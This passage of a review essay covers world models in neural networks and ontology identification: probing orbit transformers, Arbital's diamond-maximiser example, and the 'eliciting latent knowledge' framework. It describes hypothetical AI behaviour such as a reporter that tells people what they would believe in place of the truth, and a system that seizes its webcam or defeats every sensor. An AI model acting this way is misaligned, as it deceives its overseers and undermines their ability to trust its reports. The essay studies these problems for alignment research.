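The original network contained much more information about force than its fine-tuned version could use. Fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most. Speed and distance from the star became harder to read from those layers, while mass stayed equally readable. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That criticism applies to the experiment on our solar system, but the original study of force sizes used stars between 0.5 and 5 solar masses.

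Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. In a simulation of exploding stars, none of the networks predicted the next step well, and a linear probe on the best one estimated the gas's internal energy with an error of 140%. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, but only because the network learned to estimate the energy during the test.

These results show that a low score does not prove that a network lacked the distinction beforehand. But they do not refute the test as a measure of learning, because an engineer who fine-tunes a network in the ordinary way gets no benefit from knowledge that the process erases. A useful experiment would run the same tasks twice, once fine-tuning the whole network and once training only a linear readout on the unchanged network. If only the second succeeds, the network had the distinction but fine-tuning overwrote it.

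### Networks that do better

Some of the failure comes from the way the orbit network receives its data. Each coordinate is assigned to one of 7,000 bins, which start out as unrelated symbols, so the network has to learn from scratch that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that the best linear map from the released network's symbols to true coordinates reached an R² of only about 0.86. At that precision a circular orbit becomes a fuzzy cloud, which makes it hard to work out distances, let alone an inverse-square law.

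They trained new networks on continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions so that the networks learned to recover from their own errors. With these changes, what a network learned depended on how many past positions it could use.

| Past positions available | Force, R² of linear probe | Shape of the ellipse, R² of linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

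Liu and colleagues call the short-memory network Newtonian and the long-memory network Keplerian, after Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses. The Keplerian network predicted distant future positions more accurately.

Kepler's and Newton's descriptions sort histories into the same states. All of these orbits have the same star, so a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and where it is on that ellipse, and the reverse is also true. The descriptions differ in which quantities are easy to calculate from the state, and so in which new tasks are easy to learn. A strict test of which inputs share a state could not tell them apart, but the graded version can, because it uses particular functions of the state.

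The high R² for force should also be interpreted cautiously. Over short time steps, acceleration is nearly a weighted sum of three successive positions. A linear probe could therefore read the components of acceleration from any network that held two past positions and an accurate prediction of the next. Liu and colleagues did not test whether their networks learn forces from a few examples.

Christou, Kar and colleagues ran such a test on nine variants of the orbit transformer in *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (November 2026). They fine-tuned each variant with 25 force labels per orbit, for eight planets at two time scales. They scored the predicted directions by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. Ordinary next-token training gave an average cosine of 0.337.

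The best variant reached 0.544. It used positions relative to the star and was also trained to predict how its own hidden state would change as the planet moved, a task much like the next-latent task of Teoh and colleagues. It remained ahead when the researchers doubled the star's mass without further fine-tuning (0.413 against 0.271). This is progress, but 0.544 still corresponds to an angle of about 57°, and the comparison uses only one training run per variant.

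A different variant, with an extra component for interactions between bodies, predicted orbits best. Its squared position error was less than half that of the variant that learned forces best, so choosing a network by its prediction error would have missed the better learner.

### Beyond small next-token models

The networks in these experiments are small, and each trained on a single kind of data. Networks that learn to act can also perform well without a reusable model of the world. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied agents that balance poles and move simple arms. One agent, TD-MPC2, plans with a learned world model and uses other networks to estimate rewards and suggest actions. The researchers removed those other networks and planned with the world model alone. The agent did as well as before where the world model predicted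 accurately. But versions that had learned two of the tasks from camera images performed much worse, although they had done well with the other networks in place.

The evidence for large language models is thin. Vafa, Chang and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, then asked for the remaining forces. The prompt described the planet and its sun but did not identify the numbers as forces. The masses are constant within a system, so a physicist who recognised an inverse-square law would need to fit only one number. Most of the models' predictions in the five systems tested were poor.

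This test measured learning from a prompt rather than from fine-tuning, and a model that recognised the law could still fail by losing track of a long list of numbers. All three models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. A rerun would take five prompts per model.

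## From matching states to matching human concepts

Suppose a network passes every test so far. Its states match the world's, it uses them to choose its outputs, and it learns new tasks in terms of them. Someone who wants an alarm to sound when the diamond leaves the vault still has to find which of the network's states correspond to the diamond being gone. *Ontology identification* is the problem of finding whether and where a human concept appears in the categories an AI system uses.

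### Diamonds, carbon and changing physics

Arbital illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI whose only goal is to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. Diamond has a precise definition (carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms), so the difficulty cannot come from vague words or complicated human values. The AI also has unlimited computing power, but two obstacles remain.

One problem is *unknown representation*, which means that the programmers know what a diamond is but not how the AI's model of the world encodes one. If the AI predicts its webcam's images with whatever program works best, the programmers understand the program's output, because it has the same format as the images, but they don't understand anything else inside the program. They could ask for pictures of diamonds instead, but then the AI could reach its goal by taking over the webcam and showing itself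 pictures.

The other is *unknown substrate*, where the programmers may be wrong about what diamonds are made of. Arbital gives the example of an AI that can consider only universes made of classical atoms, as physicists pictured them before they knew about nuclei. When quantum experiments contradict this picture, the simplest explanation the AI can consider is that a giant computer, itself made of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The AI would then try to make diamond in the universe that supposedly contains this computer, and nobody can predict what it would do in ours.

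A chemist in the same position would conclude that carbon atoms are really nuclei with six protons and would go on looking for diamonds. Arbital calls this step rebinding and has no formula for it. Part of it requires a decision that facts alone can't determine. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and a concept that people formed before they knew about neutrons doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person once we describe minds by their parts. When better physics splits a block of the old partition, a state test can detect the split, but someone still has to decide which pieces the concept keeps.

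According to Arbital, an AI will probably face a milder version of this problem whenever it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds, long before it discovers new physics. A researcher who had located the representation of diamonds in a network's activations might therefore have to locate it again after further training.

A comment on Arbital's page objects that the toy example creates the problem by leading people to write down a model of the world and point to the diamond in it. A system that learned its concepts from experience could update them along with its physics, much as people did. This is a good objection to hand-written definitions, but the system's concepts would then depend on what it learns from human examples, which can also mislead.

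### Concepts that differ between people

People can write down the intended partition for chess, but for "the diamond is safe" they can only classify cases one by one, and they will disagree about some of them.

On the five-position line, one person might call positions 1 and 2 "near the left end" while another includes position 3. A model with the blocks {1,2}, {3} and {4,5} can express both versions. A model can express everyone's distinctions if its partition refines the *common refinement* of people's partitions, which keeps every distinction that anyone draws. The number of blocks required depends on how people differ. Ten people who put a cut-off at different points on one scale need only 11 blocks between them, while ten unrelated yes-or-no distinctions can need 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

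Languages differ in this way as well. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, point out that Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy* (lighter blue) and *siniy* (darker blue), where English has one word. Here the Russian partition refines the English one. A model whose blocks matched the English colour words exactly would pass a test in English and could not use the Russian words correctly. English and Korean verbs also divide up motion along different lines. (Having a word is not the same as having a concept, as Pierucci and colleagues note, and English speakers can obviously see the difference between the two blues.)

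So disagreement between people complicates the identity standard, which needs one intended partition, much more than it complicates refinement. Borderline cases still require a choice, and a cautious owner could set the alarm to sound whenever anyone would count the diamond as gone.

### Real diamonds and perfect fakes

Suppose a thief takes the diamond and connects the camera to a recording of it that will never fail. No action available to the vault's system will ever lead to an observation different from what it would get if the diamond were still there, so the Myhill–Nerode rule and the canonical predictive model both put "real diamond" and "perfect fake" in the same state. A network that merges the two is correct by both standards, even though the owner cares whether the diamond is still there.

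Better prediction will not help here, any more than it would help the card-handling robot to find the ace. Bisimulation over the full states of the world could separate the two cases if the diamond's presence carried its own reward. But then someone has to supply that reward during training, in cases where the camera cannot. (In the counting experiment, the researchers knew how many objects were in each image because they had generated the images.)

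Most fakes are imperfect. If the thief hangs a painted screen that might tear within a year, a system that has to predict a year of footage accurately must keep track of the screen, but one that predicts a single day loses almost no accuracy by ignoring it. Longer prediction horizons and more sensors therefore bring the behavioural partition closer to the intended one.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, agree that extra sensors are sensible but do not want to rely on them. They would rather get the system to report what it already has information about, because a sufficiently capable system might defeat all the sensors at once, and people would be in an arms race with their own AI.

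### Which block has which name

A test of whether two partitions match ignores labels, so it can't show which of the model's blocks is "position 1". Suppose an inspector extracts a five-state machine from a network's activations. The inspector sees the three moves only as x, y and z, and doesn't know where the walker started. Move x leaves every state unchanged, so it must be "stay". Moves y and z go along the row in opposite directions, and either could be "left".

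| Extracted state | Name if y is "left" | Name if y is "right" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 1 |

Both readings fit the line perfectly, with a Rand index of 1 and a variation of information of 0 bits. But a rule for "left of centre" would apply to A and B under one reading and to D and E under the other.

One labelled example can show which naming is correct, as long as it isn't an example of position 3. With a ball under one of three identical cups, there are 3! = 6 possible ways to name the states, and choosing between them takes labelled examples of two different cups. Labelled examples aren't needed if we already know what the symbols mean. For instance, if we know which code means "right" and that the walker started at the left end, we can name the state that any history leads to. States in chess or on the Manhattan map are easy to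 name because people already know what the inputs mean.

"The diamond is in the vault" isn't an input symbol. Arbital suggests two ways to find the diamond in an AI's model. One is to search for something with the right structure, such as units that are each bound to four others of the same kind, but this can run into symmetries like the one on the line. The other is to show the AI labelled pictures of diamonds and look for their cause. But in every ordinary picture of a diamond, "there is a diamond" and "the camera shows a diamond" are both true, so no number of such pictures can settle which concept the label names.

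### Reporting the truth or reporting a belief

Christiano and colleagues build their argument around this ambiguity. In their example, an AI runs the vault. A *predictor* takes the camera's recent footage and a plan for the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show. A search procedure then picks a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might produce good-looking footage by covering the lens with a picture.

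The predictor seems to have the missing information, because it has to work out how the plan affects the camera to predict the footage. The researchers therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases where people are sure of the answer and hope it will also answer truthfully in other cases. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

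Training could produce either of two reporters. One is a *direct translator*, which converts the predictor's state into human terms. For example, the predictor might store what is at every point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "abroad". The translator finds the diamond's coordinates and reports which human category they fall into. Each human category is then a union of the predictor's states, as the third standard of match requires.

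A *human simulator* takes only the footage and the plan from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it behind a convincing fake | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

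If the training data contain only cases like the first two, both reporters get the same score. If the labelers are ever fooled by a fake, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistake.

A test of the predictor's states cannot distinguish the two reporters, since both read the same predictor. Causal abstraction could show whether a given reporter depends on the diamond's location, but only after someone had found where the predictor represents that location, which is the original problem.

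#### Better training data

Christiano and colleagues look for solutions by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which that method would produce a bad reporter. One such world, even an unlikely one, is enough to reject the method.

The builder might ask someone to operate the vault, try to fool the viewers, and then label the footage based on what really happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses and the operator exploits one that a viewer doesn't think of. A reporter that simulated this viewer would now get the answer wrong in training. The breaker replies by proposing a reporter that simulates a viewer who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would match every label but still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

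AI assistants could teach people that physics. But science acquires knowledge differently from neural network training, and the breaker points out that science may need far more computation to reach the same point. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions, but that model may have no part that corresponds to "diamond". They could then label only the footage, so the search for better data leads back to ontology identification.

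#### Penalties on bad reporters

The other approach is to accept that both reporters fit the data and to penalise some property that only the human simulator should have.

| Property to penalise | Why the human simulator should have it | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It contains a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only definitions of concepts | The definitions get longer as the predictor grows, but the human model does not |
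| Computation time | It has to reason through the footage, while a translator can reuse the predictor's work | Human reasoning about the training cases may be cheap |
| Use of late steps in the predictor's calculation | It needs the finished footage | It may be clear early on that the viewer will notice nothing |
| Working with many different predictors | It needs only their footage, while a translation fits one predictor | A simulator could check which predictor it has and give nonsense answers with any other |
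| Inconsistent answers across similar cases | It reports a theft only where a viewer could detect it | A simulator could learn to keep its answers consistent |

The third counterexample involves a careful thief who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering succeeds, the viewer will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but the thief may or may not take it. A reporter under pressure to answer early can do so by predicting what the viewer will believe.

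Some of the counterexamples are weaker than others. Christiano and colleagues think a clever dataset might still give the direct translator an advantage in computation time, and they call their argument against consistency checks far from watertight. Christiano gave about even odds that some method works in every case.

The exercise also describes what could happen without estimating how often. The three researchers find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would simply translate, since the predictor has already computed what is happening in the scene. Their argument does establish that a good score on questions people can answer is not evidence about the questions they can't. None of these methods would help against the perfect fake in the previous example if the predictor represents it and the real diamond the same way.

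### A partition for an observer with limits

If people cannot write down their partition, perhaps we can derive it from their abilities. Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, defines a partition for any observer with limited memory and a limited horizon. The observer acts in a partially observable MDP, where it sees observations that depend on the state but never the state. It is a family of controllers, each with at most m memory states and a horizon of T steps.

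Two observation histories of equal length can be merged if future observations have the same probabilities after both, whichever controller in the family is acting. The canonical predictive model uses this rule too, but here it is limited to what these controllers can do. Nixon proves that merging such histories gives the smallest history-based model that preserves everything the family can observe, and that this model is unique apart from the names of its states.

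A stronger observer has a larger family of controllers. If the larger family can't distinguish two histories, the smaller one can't either, so the stronger observer's partition refines the weaker one's.

#### The Tiger problem

Nixon's main example is Tiger, a standard puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Listening has a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening the safe door has a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door has a reward of −100.

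Over ten steps there are 2,047 possible histories of sounds, including the shorter ones. For controllers that repeat one action at every step, Nixon finds 56 blocks. We get the same number by grouping the shorter histories by length and number of "left" sounds (1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 blocks), then putting all the full-length histories in one more block, because they have no future steps to compare.

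For controllers that can plan a different action for each step, there are 1,024 blocks, one for all the full-length histories and one for each of the 1,023 shorter ones. This observer merges only full-length histories, so it separates even "left, right" from "right, left". A controller that opens a door first and then listens gets information only from the second sound, which points to a different door in each of these two histories.

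#### Is this the human partition?

Nixon suggests that a person with a given working memory and attention span is an observer of this kind. If so, people should be indifferent between situations in the same block, and experiments on choices or reaction times could test this.

The idea is attractive because it would supply an explicit partition where people have none. If an AI could also do everything a person can, the refinement result would guarantee that every human block is a union of the AI's blocks, at least in the two observers' ideal partitions.

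But it is hard to say what m and T are for a person who can use a notebook, a telescope and a library. The partition also depends on what the observer believes at the start. It compares only histories of equal length, so it never groups "right, right" with "right, stay, right". A person who used such a partition would have no concept of the diamond being in the same place on two different days.

The more serious objection concerns hidden facts. In Tiger, people care about where the tiger is, but the history "left" can occur with the tiger behind either door. So "the tiger is on the left" isn't a union of blocks of histories under any version of this partition, however strong the observer.

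The partition can even discard the evidence about the hidden fact. Suppose the observer listens ten times. After ten "lefts", the tiger is about 34 million times as likely to be on the left as on the right, and after ten "rights" the reverse is true. Both histories are in the same block because nothing observable follows either of them, but someone who then had to say where the tiger is would need them in different blocks.

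Nixon says the exact guarantee covers only goals that can be calculated from observations and actions. For goals about hidden facts, there is an error bound, which Nixon calls vacuous for Tiger. The bound may not apply to Tiger at all. It assumes that the expected reward after two histories differs by at most a constant times the difference in future observations, and Nixon puts this constant at no more than 110. If a controller only ever opens the left door, its future observations are the same whatever it heard before, so the assumption requires its expected rewards to be the same too. But its expected reward for the first opening is −83.5 if it heard "left" and −6.5 if it heard "right", a difference of 77.

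Nixon's experiments found no loss of reward in Tiger for horizons of up to ten steps. This offers limited reassurance because the partition merged no histories before the final step. The controllers in this experiment also could not react to what they heard, so their best plan was to listen ten times and never open a door.

### Reasons to expect shared concepts

The gaps so far suggest that matching states guarantees very little about matching concepts. Still, there are reasons to expect networks to end up with human concepts.

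#### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell have developed an unusually precise argument of this kind. In one example, two cameras film the same pedestal, each with its own random static, producing images X₁ and X₂. A variable Λ is a *natural latent* for the images if it meets two conditions.

- Mediation: given Λ, neither image contains any further information about the other.
- Redundancy: either image alone is enough to determine Λ.

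"A diamond is on the pedestal" meets both conditions if the static never hides it and nobody tampers with the cameras.

Suppose two agents make the same predictions about the images, and each has a natural latent, Λ and Λ′. By redundancy, we can calculate Λ′ from the first image, as f(X₁), or from the second, as g(X₂). By mediation, the two images are independent once we fix Λ, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are independent as well. Since both equal Λ′, they are always equal to each other, and independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. Λ′ is therefore constant once we fix Λ, which means Λ determines Λ′. Swapping the roles shows that Λ′ determines Λ, so the two agents have the same partition.

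This explains why two very different systems might agree on a concept, without assuming they have similar brains or training. It rests on strong assumptions, though. The agents have to agree on the probabilities and on how to divide the evidence into parts, and most real concepts will meet the two conditions only approximately. It also doesn't solve the problem of fakes. If thieves sometimes put matching photographs in front of both cameras, the natural latent is "what both cameras show", and neither image reveals whether the diamond is real.

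#### Convergence between networks

A second argument is that networks become more alike as they improve. Pierucci and colleagues summarise the debate. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that capable models tend towards a shared statistical representation of reality, even when trained on different tasks and types of data. Critics found much weaker evidence for this after correcting the similarity scores for model size. The models' representations still matched in which items were close neighbours, which the critics call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

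The part that survived may be the more useful one for partitions, because blocks depend more on which cases lie close together than on the overall layout. But agreement between networks doesn't show that they agree with people. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two networks could converge on the same distinction without any human having a concept for it. Cifuentes's stability results have the same limit, because they compare models only with other models.

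Researchers trained a network to map the smells of molecules, and its map also predicted how the receptors, brains and behaviour of distantly related animals respond to them. Pierucci and colleagues cite this result to show that networks can organise a domain for which people have few words. It is also encouraging for matching a model's states to human concepts, because it suggests that the structure of the domain pushes quite different learners towards similar groupings.

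#### Shared training data

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and then from people's instructions and ratings. Human categories are among the strongest regularities in that material, so Pierucci and colleagues expect a large overlap between the models' concepts and human ones. Researchers have found representations of truth, sentiment, location, refusal and many other human concepts inside these models.

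This makes it likely that a model can understand the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" It is weaker evidence that the model will answer truthfully, because the same human text that teaches a model human concepts also helps it learn to simulate human beliefs, and so to act as a human simulator.

### Concepts without a human counterpart

The main claim of *Xeno-Interpretability* is that a language model may represent and use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Pierucci and colleagues use the term "xeno-representations" for any distinctions that a model represents and uses but people cannot interpret.

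Part of the argument is mathematical. Finite descriptions are countable, meaning they could all be put in a numbered list. An infinite set of internal states has uncountably many subsets, so most subsets have no finite description. A real network with N possible internal states has 2ᴺ subsets of those states, far more than there are short descriptions.

This is correct but has little bearing on trained networks. A network's code and weights are a finite description of it, so any distinction it computes also has a finite description. For example, "the states in which this neuron's activation exceeds 0.5" describes one such distinction. No distinction that a network computes can therefore belong to the indescribable majority. The important question is whether some of them lack a short description that makes sense to people, and Pierucci and colleagues agree that only experiments can answer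 it.

Their argument about bias is better. Probes need labels, and the labels come from concepts people already have. Even when researchers search without labels, they tend to count a finding as a success when somebody can name it. Researchers may therefore keep finding familiar concepts because those are what they look for.

Researchers could locate a xeno-representation, change it and measure the effects without being able to say what it stands for. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, an unexpected chord at the end of a musical phrase, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late branch in a computer program that changes its result. "Violated expectation" describes all of these roughly but perhaps not exactly. Pierucci and colleagues propose searching for structures that recur across contexts and affect behaviour, but for which human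 descriptions remain weak or unstable. The examples so far are hypothetical.

How much this would matter depends on how the alien distinctions relate to the human ones. An alarm for the diamond can still work if the alien distinctions only divide human blocks further, but they cause trouble if they cut across those blocks. A model might group situations by a feature of the footage that goes with a safe diamond in some cases and a stolen one in others. An alarm built on that group would either miss some thefts or go off when the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues likewise consider a complete change of physics, with atoms or strings in place of objects, a useful mental picture but not very likely. They are far more concerned about messy differences that nobody could describe as a higher or lower level of detail.

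### Sorting the same cases

A direct way to compare concepts is to have people and a model sort the same cases and then compare the groupings. The model's score should be judged against how well people agree with each other. Suppose two people sort 20 pictures into "diamond" and "not a diamond" and disagree about two of them. Their groupings differ on a pair of pictures when exactly one picture in the pair is disputed, which happens in 2 × 18 = 36 of the 190 pairs. The Rand index, the share of pairs on which the groupings agree, is therefore 0.81. A model that scores 0.81 against each person is, by this measure, as close to them as they are to each other.

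An average can hide the errors that matter. The two people might disagree about a chipped stone and an uncut one, while the model might misjudge the only two convincing fakes in the set. Both comparisons give 0.81, but only the model's errors should concern a vault owner.

Asking a language model to sort the cases in words has another weakness, because the model could predict how people would sort them without using those groups for anything else. A learning test would be harder to pass this way. An experimenter could teach people and the model an invented label from a few examples, without explaining it, and then compare how they label new cases. This test uses the same logic as the inductive bias probe, with human choices in place of a known state.

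Separating a concept of diamonds from a concept of what people believe about diamonds also requires cases where a fake fools the human participants. In these cases, only the experimenter can know the right answer, for example because the vault is a simulation and the experimenter planned the theft.
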